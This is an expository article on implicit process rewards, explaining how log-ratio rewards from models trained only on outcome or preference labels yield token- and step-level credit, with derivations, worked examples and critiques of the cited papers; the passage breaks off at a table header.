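# Implicit process rewards: step-level credit from models trained only on outcomes or preferences

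## Background: outcome labels, step labels and the cost of scoring each step

An implicit process reward is a score for each step or token (a word or part of a word) of a language model's answer, given by a scoring model trained only on judgements of whole answers. Researchers want such scores to pick the best of several answers to a hard question and to train models to reason better. Much of the work concerns mathematics, where a program can quickly check a final answer but finding a faulty step takes a careful reader.

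Here is a small problem. An adult ticket costs 5 dollars more than a child ticket, and three adult tickets and two child tickets together cost 65 dollars. What does a child ticket cost? A model answers:

1. Let a child ticket cost c dollars. Then 3(c + 5) + 2c = 65.
2. Expanding the bracket gives 3c + 5 + 2c = 65, so 5c + 5 = 65.
3. Subtracting 5 gives 5c = 60, so c = 12.
4. A child ticket costs 12 dollars.

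The mistake is in step 2. The 3 should also multiply the 5, which gives 5c + 15 = 65 and a price of 10 dollars. The arithmetic in steps 3 and 4 is correct, but it uses the wrong equation from step 2.

An outcome label is a judgement on the whole answer, in this case "incorrect". Where no program can check the result, people often compare two answers instead, and the outcome label is then "preferred" or "rejected". A step label is a judgement on one step. Step 1 is labelled "correct" and step 2 "incorrect", which locates the mistake. The labels for steps 3 and 4 depend on convention. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) supervised its model only up to the first incorrect step and gave no verdict on the rest. *AutoPRM* (2024) had annotators look for the first significant error and counted every step from there on as incorrect. A labeller who asked only whether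 each line follows from the one before would mark both steps correct.

Outcome labels that come from automatically checking the final answer mark a solution as correct even when it reaches the right number through bad reasoning. Lightman and colleagues call these cases false positives.

### Policies, rewards and values

The policy is the model that writes the answers. A reward is a numerical score for its output. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a complete answer, and a process reward model (PRM) gives a score to each step or token.

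The simplest use of either kind of reward model is best-of-N selection, which samples N answers from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A PRM's step scores must first be combined into a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step is correct; another common choice is to take the lowest step score. With both methods, one low-scoring step is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

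The other use is policy-gradient reinforcement learning. The policy samples answers, the reward model grades them, and an update makes tokens with above-baseline reward more likely and the rest less likely. If only the outcome is rewarded, every token in the ticket solution gets the same downward push, including those in step 1, which is correct. A good PRM would concentrate the push on step 2.

The prefix value is the estimated chance that a given model, continuing from a partial answer, will reach a correct final answer. Suppose that the policy solves the ticket problem 70% of the time from scratch, 90% of the time after writing step 1, and 10% of the time after writing step 2. It still succeeds sometimes after step 2 because it occasionally goes back and corrects the error. The advantage of a step is how much better it is than what the policy would do on average at that point. Here it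 is +0.2 for step 1 (0.9 − 0.7) and −0.8 for step 2 (0.1 − 0.9). Both quantities depend on which model continues the answer. A stronger model would recover from step 2 more often, so the value after step 2 would be higher even though the step contains the same algebra error.

### What step labels cost

The direct way to get step labels is to have people write them. Lightman and colleagues showed human labellers model-written solutions to problems from MATH, a dataset of hard school-level problems, and asked them to label each step positive, negative or neutral. They collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. About 800,000 labels, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, remained after filtering and make up the training set PRM800K.

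Quality control took a lot of work. To join the main phase, labellers had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The researchers then mixed control questions into the main task and dropped labellers whose performance declined. In an earlier phase, labellers had judged several alternative continuations at each step. This proved cumbersome, so the researchers had them label whole solutions instead, only up to the first negative step.

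On recent physics, chemistry, calculus and competition-mathematics exams, best-of-100 selection with the PRM, which was trained on step labels, got 72.9% of questions right, against 63.8% with an ORM and 61.3% with a majority vote. The comparison is not quite clean, because the ORM was trained on a different and roughly ten times larger set of solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which only the kind of label differed, using their large PRM in place of human labellers, and step labels again gave better results. They explain the gap by credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of an answer led to its result. On hard problems most sampled solutions contain an error somewhere, so another "incorrect" label gives a reward model little information. Uesato and colleagues (2022) had earlier found the two kinds of label about equally good on grade-school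 problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute that finding mostly to scale, since a little step supervision does about as well as a lot of outcome supervision.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps by sampling instead of human annotation. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, so its step label is an estimate of the prefix value. To label a step, the method cuts the solution off after that step, has a language model called the "completer" finish it N times, and checks each final answer against the known one. The soft estimate is the fraction of continuations that reach the correct answer. The hard estimate is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

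The ticket solution shows how the hard estimate can go wrong. If N is 8, seven continuations from step 2 might reach 12 dollars while one corrects the error and reaches 10. The soft estimate is then 0.125, which is about right for a faulty step, but the hard estimate is 1, so the step counts as good. Wang and colleagues annotated 160 steps by hand and found that hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer agreed with theirs 86% of the time at N = 4, but less often as N grew, which they attribute to false positives. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones. They still trained on hard labels, because these fit a standard language-model training pipeline, and saw no substantial difference between the reward models trained on each kind of label.

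The 86% figure may overstate the quality of the training labels, which came from a smaller completer, with 7 billion parameters, at N = 8. Wang and colleagues found that smaller completers label less well, and that labels got markedly worse when they removed the evaluated problems from the completer's training data. A good step can also get a bad label if the completer can hardly solve the problem, because all eight continuations from it may fail. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels* that soft estimates are too low in this case.

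The labels are noisy but were useful for training. Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 77.9% to 84.1% with a reward after every step and to 81.8% with a single reward from an ORM. On MATH, it rose from 28.6% to 33.0% with step rewards and to 31.3% with the single reward.

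The drawback of this method is the computation it needs. In Yuan and colleagues' example, sampling eight continuations after each step of a ten-step solution takes 80 answers, and labelling another solution to the same problem takes another 80. The work is less than that of 80 full answers, because continuations that start late are short. The continuations add up to 8 × (9 + 8 + … + 1 + 0) = 360 steps, the length of 36 full answers. Yuan and colleagues report a similar figure for data collection and training combined, 38.8 times the computation of training on outcome labels alone. Wang and colleagues list this computation among the limitations of their method, but note that it is still far cheaper than human annotation.

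Researchers have since tried many other sources of step labels, including formal proof checkers, tree search that locates the first error, and hybrids that ask a human only when the automatic signal is uncertain (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Process Reward Models*). Recent labels are still noisy. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) labels steps by sampling continuations, and a manual check of 450 labels corrected 46. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models that search for documents before they answer, uses a language model to judge the steps, and a human audit of 50 solutions agreed with 84% of its labels. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.82 on steps that give an answer but 0.12, barely better than chance, on steps of intermediate reasoning. This is discouraging because most people want a PRM for intermediate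 reasoning.

### Reading a score off two language models

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to build a reward model: add a linear layer on top of a language model's final layer to turn the hidden state (the network's internal representation of the text so far) into a single number. This is an explicit reward model, and it can produce a number at every token. Lightman and colleagues trained their ORM to predict the solution's outcome label at every token, but used only the number at the last token as the score.

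A log-ratio reward uses two language models and no added layer. One is the reference model, which stays fixed. The other usually starts as a copy of it and is then trained on outcome labels, so that answers with good labels become more probable and answers with bad labels less probable. The reward for a piece of text is positive if the trained model gives it a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative if it gives it a lower one. A constant called beta sets the scale. Because language models assign a probability to each token in turn, every token gets its own score, and these scores add up to the score of the whole answer. In the ticket solution, the bare "5" in step 2 would ideally get a strongly negative score, because the trained model should have learned that 15 is more probable there.

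Yuan and colleagues call a PRM that works this way an implicit PRM. It has cost nobody a single step label, though anyone who uses it has to run two models to get a score. (Zheng and colleagues use the term more loosely, for nearly any method that infers step rewards without step labels.)

In May 2023 Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and implicitly defines a log-ratio reward for whole answers. In April 2024 *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) extended this reward to single tokens. It argued that a DPO-trained model works as a Q-function, an estimate of the total future reward that follows from choosing a given token at a given point. In one example, the researchers altered a summary of a post about a salary negotiation, changing the offer from 38k to 250k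 and the entry-level job to a management one, and the token scores singled out both changes. They described this as a qualitative sign that called for larger studies. In December 2024 Yuan and colleagues showed that any training loss that fits a log-ratio reward to outcome labels yields the same token scores, even when the labels are plain right-or-wrong judgements without pairs. They tested the resulting implicit process reward models (PRMs) on mathematics. PRIME, which Cui and colleagues published in February 2025, brought the method into reinforcement learning by deriving process rewards from outcome labels while the policy trains. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, gives the prohibitive cost of step labels as the motive. In July 2025 *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) argued that log-ratio rewards generalise worse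 than explicit ones. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applied log-ratio rewards to the successive actions of AI agents and noted that PRIME works only where the outcome is a plain success or failure. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026), which deals with whole turns of a conversation, also criticises token-level scores for often generalising poorly despite fitting their training data well.

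It is still unclear what the token scores mean. Suppose the ticket solution has 80 tokens and a total score of −4. The whole −4 could fall on the bare "5" in step 2, or each token could score −0.05, so that steps 1 and 2 look the same. The training loss depends only on the total, so for this one answer it is equal in both cases. The rest of the data might distinguish them, because step 1 will appear in many correct solutions and the botched expansion in few, and learning this difference should help a model judge new answers. Lightman and colleagues thought the difference would be hard to learn from outcome labels alone. The mathematics and the experiments have to settle whether log-ratio rewards carry information about individual steps or only spread the outcome signal over the tokens.

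## How a log-ratio reward is split into token and step rewards

The token scores of a log-ratio reward add up to the score of the whole answer because the logarithm turns a product of token probabilities into a sum. The meaning of the token scores depends on where the reward for the whole answer comes from.

In the formulas below, x is the prompt and y is an answer consisting of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ. The trained model's probability is p, the reference model's is p₀, and β is beta. Logarithms are natural. The log-ratio reward of an answer is

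R(y) = β log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ).

### The DPO loss

DPO assumes that people's preferences follow the standard Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a hidden reward r, and a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The probability is 50% if the rewards are equal and 75% if A's reward is higher by 1.1.

The other starting point is the usual goal of reinforcement learning from preferences, which is to maximise the average reward without moving too far from the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance as the average of log(p/p₀) over answers that the policy writes, and beta is the price per unit of distance. This problem has a known solution, which Rafailov and colleagues took as the basis of DPO in 2023:

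p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too long to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's for the same prompt. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, the DPO loss is therefore

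loss = −log σ( R(A) − R(B) ).

Suppose that training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. With beta at 1, R(A) is 0.693 and R(B) is −0.693. The difference of 1.386 corresponds to an 80% chance that a person prefers A, and the loss is 0.223. In practice beta is much smaller, and Yuan and colleagues used 0.05. At that value, the same 80% requires the two log-ratios to differ by 27.7, so the probability ratios differ by a factor of about a trillion. Spread evenly over two answers of 300 tokens each, that difference changes each token's probability by only about 5%.

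Training on each pair raises the log-probability of A and lowers that of B. The size of the change is proportional to σ(R(B) − R(A)), the probability that the current model gives to the wrong ordering, so pairs that the model already orders correctly with confidence have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the language model degenerate. The loss for a single pair gives every token in A the same weight, so any difference between tokens has to come from how the model generalises across many answers.

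The 2023 paper also proves that a log-ratio reward can represent the preferences of any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model. Subtracting β log Z(x) from the original reward gives a log-ratio reward with the same preferences and the same best policy. The subtraction shifts the rewards of all answers to a prompt by the same amount, so it doesn't change which answers are preferred. Preference pairs therefore don't determine whether a score of 2 on one prompt is better than a score of 1 on another.

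### Writing an answer as a series of choices

The derivation above treats the whole answer as one choice. *From r to Q* (Rafailov et al., 2024) repeats it with one choice per token. The state s is the prompt and the tokens so far, the action a is the next token, and the new state s′ is s with a appended. Each token can have its own reward r(s, a), and the Bradley–Terry model compares answers by the sums of these rewards. No reward follows the token that ends the answer.

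The idea is older than DPO. *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018) used the same kind of formula to turn a reward for a whole sequence into values for single tokens, working backwards from the end.

For the best policy under the KL penalty, three equations hold:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log p₀(a | s) + V(s′)

V(s) = β log Σₐ exp( Q(s, a)/β )

p(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/β )

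Q is the total future reward after choosing token a, with the reference model's log-probability added as part of the penalty. V is the soft value of the state, and it is 0 at the end of an answer. The third equation gives β log p(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting the first equation for Q and moving the reference term to the left gives

β log( p(a | s) / p₀(a | s) ) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The left side is the log-ratio reward of one token. The right side is the token's advantage, which is its immediate reward r(s, a) plus the change it causes in the soft value V. In the ticket problem, the only reward comes at the end, when a checker compares the final price with the known one. For every earlier token r(s, a) is 0, so the log-ratio reward is exactly the change in V. Writing 5 where 15 belongs makes a correct ending much less likely, so V drops at that token and its log-ratio reward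 is negative, although nobody has labelled the step.

When the token equations are added up over an answer, every V cancels except the first and the last. The last is 0. The first, V at the prompt, takes the place of β log Z(x) and cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, which leaves the original DPO loss. The token-level derivation therefore leaves the training unchanged and only gives its result a new interpretation.

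The V terms cancel only if the two answers in a pair share a prompt and are both complete. The proof that rewards and Q-functions correspond one to one also requires a process that never returns to an earlier state, which is true of text generation because it only adds tokens. The current state and action must also fully determine the next state, so the result would not carry over unchanged to an agent whose tools return unpredictable outputs.

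Preferences between whole answers also don't determine a unique token-level reward. Adding any function of the next state to a reward and subtracting the same function of the current state leaves the preferences and the best policy unchanged. For example, one reward function might subtract 1 point at the faulty "5" in the ticket solution, while another subtracts it at the last token of every solution containing the fault. Both give the same log-ratio reward, which falls where a good outcome became less likely. This helps locate errors, but a grader might have taken off the point elsewhere.

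The equations also describe the best policy for a reward, which a trained model only approximates. However, the 2024 paper notes that any language model is the best policy for some reward function, though that function may not be smooth or well-behaved. The token equation therefore holds even for a badly trained model, but with a bad reward on the right-hand side. According to Rafailov and colleagues, how close the learned advantage comes to that of the true reward depends on the training data.

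A token can also get a negative reward without being a mistake. If the reference model writes the text, the average log-ratio reward at any point is −β times a KL divergence, which is never positive. Once the two models differ, ordinary text from the reference model therefore gets slightly negative scores on average. In the paper's summarisation run, which began with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the scores of preferred and rejected summaries both fell during training while the gap between them grew.

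If a trained model's probabilities already include future reward, then searching for its most probable answer should find a highly rewarded one. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers and extends each of them. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with the ones people had preferred. Five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15% over one beam. With more beams, the win rate fell and the summaries grew very long. Rafailov and colleagues took this as a sign of over-optimising the reward. The gain supports reading the probabilities as values, but only for whole summaries.

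### The altered summaries

The paper's evidence for token-level rewards is a set of examples in which the researchers altered a summary and coloured each token by its log-ratio reward. The scoring model was Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, trained by DPO with beta at 0.1 on 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. In the two examples besides the salary one, the low scores fell on an invented "busted knee" in a summary of a runner's post about shin splints, and on "iPhone" in a summary of a post about choosing a video camera.

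In the salary example, the scores returned to ordinary levels after the false "250k" and dropped again at "management position". An ORM that merely lowered its estimate of success after the first mistake would have given every later token a low score. Rafailov and colleagues think this pattern may reflect an ability to combine parts of different training examples, which would be useful for reasoning tasks such as code and mathematics.

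Still, these three cases were hand-picked and give no error rate, and each false detail contradicts the post in a word or two. A wrong expansion of a bracket is harder to spot. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), a thesis, plotted the same token rewards for a pair of answers and concluded that DPO has limits in giving precise token-level preferences. That is also a single example, and the thesis uses it to promote a competing method. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the size of the token rewards through a training run. The ranking of the tokens moved steadily closer to its final order, but the overlap in the top fifth of tokens stayed limited. Which tokens appear most important therefore depends partly on when training stops.

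### Training on right-or-wrong labels

DPO needs pairs. For a hard mathematics problem, all eight sampled solutions may be wrong, and then there is no correct one to pair them with. Yuan and colleagues avoid this with the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for yes-or-no classification. Let l be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Then

loss = −( l · log σ(R(y)) + (1 − l) · log(1 − σ(R(y))) ).

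(The paper omits the formula's leading minus sign, evidently by mistake, since training has to minimise the loss.) R(y) is now the model's log-odds that the answer is correct, so 0 means 50%, 1.1 means 75% and −1.1 means 25%. The loss pushes the trained model's probability of a correct answer above the reference model's, and its probability of an incorrect answer below. It treats each answer separately, so eight wrong solutions to one problem are eight usable examples.

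Yuan and colleagues also trained reward models with DPO, KTO and NCA, three losses from preference training. They define a step's reward as its advantage, which is how much the step changes the value, so a sound step that leaves the value unchanged scores about 0. Lightman and colleagues had used the step's correctness instead, and *Math-Shepherd* had used the value itself.

### The running total as a soft value

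The value in that definition is the running total of the token rewards. For the first t tokens it is

Qₜ = β log( p(y₁ | x) / p₀(y₁ | x) ) + … + β log( p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / p₀(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ).

Proposition 3.1 of Yuan and colleagues gives this sum a meaning. Imagine that the reference model completes the partial answer in every possible way, and that the trained and reference models together give each completed answer its outcome reward R. The proposition is that

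Qₜ = β log( average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's completions ).

This is the soft value of the partial answer. For the proof, let u be the partial answer y₁…yₜ and z any completion of it, so that uz is a whole answer. The notation omits the prompt because it is the same throughout.

1. By the definition of the log-ratio reward, exp(R(uz)/β) = p(uz) / p₀(uz).
2. Both models build an answer token by token, so p(uz) = p(u) · p(z | u), and the same holds for p₀. Hence exp(R(uz)/β) = ( p(u)/p₀(u) ) · ( p(z | u)/p₀(z | u) ).
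3. To average over the reference model's completions, multiply by p₀(z | u) and sum over all z. This gives Σ p₀(z | u) · ( p(u)/p₀(u) ) · ( p(z | u)/p₀(z | u) ).
4. The two factors p₀(z | u) cancel. The ratio p(u)/p₀(u) does not depend on z and moves outside the sum, which leaves ( p(u)/p₀(u) ) · Σ p(z | u).
5. The trained model's probabilities for all completions of u add up to 1, so the average is p(u)/p₀(u).
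6. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by beta gives β log( p(u)/p₀(u) ). Since p(u) and p₀(u) are products of token probabilities, this is the sum of token log-ratios up to t, which is Qₜ.

Yuan and colleagues prove the same result by induction. They start at the last token, where the answer is complete and Qₜ equals R, and move back one token at a time, repeating the cancellation in line 4 for each token. The proof assumes that the reference model gives nonzero probability to every completion the trained model can write, and that answers end.

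Unlike the sampled estimates in *Math-Shepherd*, this average covers all completions, and computing it takes only the two models' probabilities for the tokens already written. However, the reward inside the average is the trained model's own outcome reward, R, which can be wrong. The proof holds for any two language models, however they were trained, so its usefulness for judging steps depends on how well training has fitted R to the real outcomes.

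Qₜ is the logarithm of an average of exponentials (a log-mean-exponential), so the formula does not support the paper's statement that Qₜ "represents an exact expectation" of the outcome reward. Qₜ equals the plain average only if every completion has the same reward. Otherwise it is higher, because the exponential gives the best completions extra weight.

Qₜ also has a pessimistic reading. If the trained model writes the completions, then Qₜ = −β log( average of exp(−R/β) ), which gives the worst completions extra weight. The proof is the one above with p and p₀ exchanged. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024), which develops step rewards of the same type, calls the score "soft-optimistic" with a weaker initial policy and "soft-pessimistic" with a strong one. Its parameter η works in the opposite direction from β, since a higher η puts more weight on the best paths.

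### Between the average and the maximum

Proposition 3.2 places the soft value between two familiar quantities:

average of R ≤ Qₜ ≤ largest R,

where both refer to the reference model's completions. As beta goes to infinity, Qₜ approaches the average, and as beta goes to 0, it approaches the maximum. Yuan and colleagues state this without proof, but the reasons are short. The exponential function curves upwards, so the average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average, which gives the lower bound. No average exceeds its largest term, which gives the upper one. For a very large beta, R/β is tiny, exp(R/β) is close to 1 + R/β, and the formula reduces to the average of R. For a very small beta, the exponential of the largest reward is so much bigger than the others that it decides the result.

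Take a partial answer with two equally probable completions, one with reward 1.099 and one with −1.099. The average is 0 and the maximum is 1.099. The soft value is 0.060 with beta at 10, 0.511 with beta at 1, and 1.029 with beta at 0.1. (This keeps the two rewards fixed while beta changes, as the proposition does, although R itself contains beta.)

The bounds correspond to the soft and hard estimates in *Math-Shepherd*. Yuan and colleagues consider the soft estimate too low and the hard estimate too high. A value in between could reduce both errors, which is a reasonable motivation. But it could also be further from the truth than the better of the two estimates, so the proposition alone does not guarantee a gain in accuracy.

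### A two-step example

A small example shows how the outcome signal reaches a single step. Every answer has two steps, each either sound or unsound. The reference model writes a sound step with probability 1/2 each time, so each of the four possible answers has probability 1/4. Only the answer with two sound steps is correct. Beta is 1.

Training on outcome labels has raised the probability of sound-sound to 3/4 and lowered that of each of the other three answers to 1/12. The outcome reward of sound-sound is then log(3/4 ÷ 1/4) = log 3 = 1.099, and that of each wrong answer is log(1/12 ÷ 1/4) = −1.099. As log-odds, these rewards correspond to a 75% and a 25% chance of being correct. The fit is complete in the sense that all four answers have the total reward they should, which is high for the correct answer and equally low for the three wrong ones.

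Each step's reward is the log of the ratio between the trained model's probability for that step and the reference model's, which is 1/2 for every step here. The trained model begins with a sound step with probability 3/4 + 1/12 = 5/6, so a sound first step earns log(5/3) = 0.511. An unsound first step has probability 1/6 and earns log(1/3) = −1.099. After a sound first step, the trained model continues soundly with probability (3/4) ÷ (5/6) = 9/10, which earns log(9/5) = 0.588. It continues unsoundly with probability 1/10, which earns log(1/5) = −1.609. After an unsound first step, the trained model also gives each continuation probability 1/2, so the second step earns log 1 = 0.

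| Answer | Trained probability | Reward of step 1 | Reward of step 2 | Total | Change in prefix value, steps 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound-sound | 3/4 | +0.511 | +0.588 | +1.099 | +1/4, +1/2 |
| sound-unsound | 1/12 | +0.511 | −1.609 | −1.099 | +1/4, −1/2 |
| unsound-sound | 1/12 | −1.099 | 0 | −1.099 | −1/4, 0 |
| unsound-unsound | 1/12 | −1.099 | 0 | −1.099 | −1/4, 0 |

The first unsound step in each wrong answer is penalized, although the labels covered only whole answers. The last column gives the true advantages for comparison. The reference model succeeds with probability 1/4 at the start, 1/2 after a sound first step and 0 after an unsound one. The step rewards have the same signs as the changes in these probabilities and are 0 in the same places. Both are also more negative for the second-step error, because success was more likely after a sound first step than at the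 start.

The unsound-sound row shows how an advantage differs from a step label. Someone judging each step by itself would mark the second step as correct. Its reward is 0, the same as that of the unsound second step in the row below, because by then the answer can no longer be correct. In mathematics, a later step can often repair an earlier error, and that step would earn a positive reward.

The trained model could not have split the total of −1.099 for sound-unsound evenly, with −0.549 for each step. A language model scores a step before it writes the next one, so a sound first step must have the same reward whether the answer later succeeds or fails. Splitting both totals evenly would give that step +0.549 in sound-sound and −0.549 in sound-unsound. Because the two answers share their first step, their totals can differ only through the second. Proposition 3.1 shows that the totals of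 all four answers determine the value after the first step. Here that value is the log-mean-exponential of 1.099 and −1.099, which is the 0.511 from the previous calculation.

Further training does not change which step is penalized. If the probability of sound-sound rises to 0.97 and the others fall to 0.01 each, the sound first step has a reward of 0.673 and the unsound second step after it has one of −3.892. Changing beta while keeping the same two models would multiply every reward in the table by the same factor.

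A complete fit therefore puts the blame on the right step, but it requires correct totals for all completions that share a beginning, including those that never occur in the training data. This is easy with four possible answers, but for real solutions of several hundred tokens, the training data contain only a handful of completions of any given beginning. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, call the token credits "weakly identified" because training constrains only the total for a complete answer, and many ways of dividing that total among the tokens fit the same outcome label.

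## What the mathematics leaves open

Proposition 3.1 holds for badly trained models as well as good ones. In the earlier two-step example, the reference model writes each of the four answers with probability 1/4, only sound-sound is correct, and beta is 1. Suppose someone accidentally swaps the labels, and training lowers the probability of sound-sound to 1/10 and raises that of each wrong answer to 3/10. The outcome reward is then log(0.4) = −0.916 for the correct answer and log(1.2) = 0.182 for each wrong one.

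A sound first step now has probability 4/10 instead of 1/2, so its running total is log(0.8) = −0.223. This equals the log-mean-exponential of −0.916 and 0.182, as the proposition requires. An unsound first step scores +0.182, which is higher than the sound step's score even though the identity holds exactly. Proposition 3.2 also holds, since −0.223 lies between the average of the two rewards (−0.367) and the larger one (0.182).

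### Lying between two estimates

Yuan and colleagues infer from Proposition 3.2 that their scores can be more accurate than labels from sampled continuations, but this inference has several problems.

The bounds in the proposition come from the trained model's reward R, while the estimates in *Math-Shepherd* come from a program checking the final answers. The two pairs of numbers are equal only if R already matches the program's result on every completion, which is the goal of training.

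Yuan and colleagues' assumption that the soft estimate is too low is also doubtful. If the average covers all completions and the verdicts are right, the estimate equals the prefix value of the model that writes the completions. With eight samples, a step with a 5% chance of success gets an estimate of 0 about two times in three and 12.5% or more otherwise, but these errors cancel on average. The soft estimate is too low only by a different standard, such as a stronger solver's chance of success or whether the step is correct.

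Where the soft value falls between the average and maximum reward also matters. Suppose that the reward is ideal, 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one, and that beta is 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used. If one continuation in eight succeeds, the average is 0.125, the maximum is 1 and the soft value is 0.896. If one in a hundred succeeds, the soft value is still 0.770. At this beta the soft value is close to the hard estimate, so it too gives high values to faulty steps that the model occasionally repairs.

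The ticket problem shows the effect on the step scores. Suppose the chance of success falls from 10% after the incorrect expansion in step 2 to 1% after step 3. It is 0 once the answer has ended with 12 dollars.

| Point in the solution | Chance of success | Change in prefix value | Soft value (beta 0.05) | Change in soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 70% | | 0.982 | |
| After step 1 | 90% | +0.20 | 0.995 | +0.013 |
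| After step 2 (the error) | 10% | −0.80 | 0.885 | −0.110 |
| After step 3 | 1% | −0.09 | 0.770 | −0.115 |
| After step 4 (end) | 0% | −0.01 | 0 | −0.770 |

The prefix value puts nearly all the blame on step 2, while the soft value puts about 11% there and 78% on the last line, where it becomes too late to correct anything. At a small beta, the change in the soft value depends on the ratio between success chances, so every tenfold fall in the chance of success lowers the soft value by 0.115, whether from 100% to 10% or from 1% to 0.1%. The two-step example didn't show this difference because no later step could repair an unsound one.

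The table assumes an idealised reward, and a trained model may not behave this way. But the assumed gap between right and wrong answers is not extreme. A gap of 1 at beta 0.05 means that the log-ratios differ by 20, while DPO at the same beta needs a difference of 27.7 to give the preferred answer in a pair 80% probability. Where the blame falls depends on the size of beta relative to the gap, so a larger beta with the same gap would move the blame towards step 2.

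### Every prompt starts at zero

Before the first token, the running total of the token rewards is 0 for every prompt. By Proposition 3.1, the average of exp(R/β) over all the reference model's answers to a prompt is therefore exactly 1, which limits how high the rewards can go.

Suppose that the reference model solves a problem in 90% of its attempts, and that all correct answers get the same reward R. Averaged over all attempts, the exponential of reward divided by β is 1. Correct answers contribute 0.9 · exp(R/β) to this average and wrong answers cannot contribute less than 0, so R is at most β ln(1/0.9), which is about 0.005 when β is 0.05. The cross-entropy loss treats R as log-odds, so this reward means at most a 50.1% chance that an answer is correct, even though the model solves the problem 90% of the time. If the correct answers get different rewards, their average reward has the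 same upper limit.

| Share of attempts that the reference model gets right | Highest average reward for correct answers (beta 0.05) | Read as a chance of being correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.005 | 50.1% |
| 50% | 0.035 | 50.9% |
| 10% | 0.115 | 52.9% |
| 1% | 0.230 | 55.7% |

The ceiling on the reward is lowest for the easiest problems, so the reward cannot reflect that a problem is easy. That information is in the term β log Z(x), which cancels in DPO but matters for the cross-entropy loss, because that loss compares each answer's reward with a fixed threshold of 0.

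What follows is an inference from the bound, not a reported finding. On fresh correct answers to the 90% problem, the cross-entropy loss averages at least 0.691, barely below the 0.693 of a model that gives every answer a 50% chance. The loss on the training answers can still go far lower. A particular solution of several hundred tokens has a minute probability under the reference model, so training can multiply that probability many times and give the solution a high reward. But that reward cannot extend to correct answers in general. On easy problems, a very low loss on correct answers would therefore be a sign of memorised text, and any improvement that transfers to new answers has to come mostly from lowering the rewards of wrong ones.

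Gao and colleagues restore the missing information when they update their reward model during reinforcement learning. They estimate the share μ of correct answers for each prompt and add log(μ/(1 − μ)) to the score before computing the loss. When 90% of answers are correct, this term is 2.197, which alone corresponds to a 90% chance of being correct, so the log-ratio only has to capture how one answer differs from the others. They introduced the term to handle the imbalance between correct and incorrect answers, but it also removes this limit.

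Best-of-N selection is unaffected, because it compares answers to a single problem and any constant for that problem drops out. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* proves that a log-ratio reward can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ even when the probability of writing a correct answer has grown by a factor of at most exp(δ/β) over the reference model's. If the reference model finds a correct answer once in a million attempts, a model can reach a margin of 0.05 at β = 0.05 while finding one at most 2.7 times in a million. The paper also tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Log-ratio models built on the one-billion-parameter Pythia ranked valid routes above invalid ones 99.3% of the time on new networks but could not write a single valid route.

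Each step's reward has a similar upper limit, because no probability exceeds 1. At beta 0.05, a step that the reference model would write 90% of the time can receive at most 0.005, while one it would write 1% of the time can receive up to 0.23. Penalties have no such limit. A routine sound step therefore scores about 0, as an advantage should, but an unusual sound step can score much higher. Yuan and colleagues noticed a related effect, in which a good step gets a low reward if both models assign it high probability, and a bad step gets a higher reward than it should if both assign it low probability. They consider this a drawback for selecting answers but a benefit in reinforcement learning, where small rewards keep the policy from overtraining on steps it already handles well.

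### One training pair and two ways to assign the blame

The step scores can be wrong even if the totals are right for every answer in the training data. Suppose the data for the two-step problem consist of a single pair, in which an answer with two sound steps is preferred to one with an unsound first step and a sound second step.

The model from the earlier example, which we can call the early-blame model, gives probability 3/4 to sound-sound and 1/12 to each other answer. A late-blame model keeps the first step unchanged, with probability 1/2 each for sound and unsound. It then writes a sound second step with probability 0.9 after a sound first step and 0.1 after an unsound one.

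| Answer | Early-blame model: step 1, step 2 | Total | Late-blame model: step 1, step 2 | Total |
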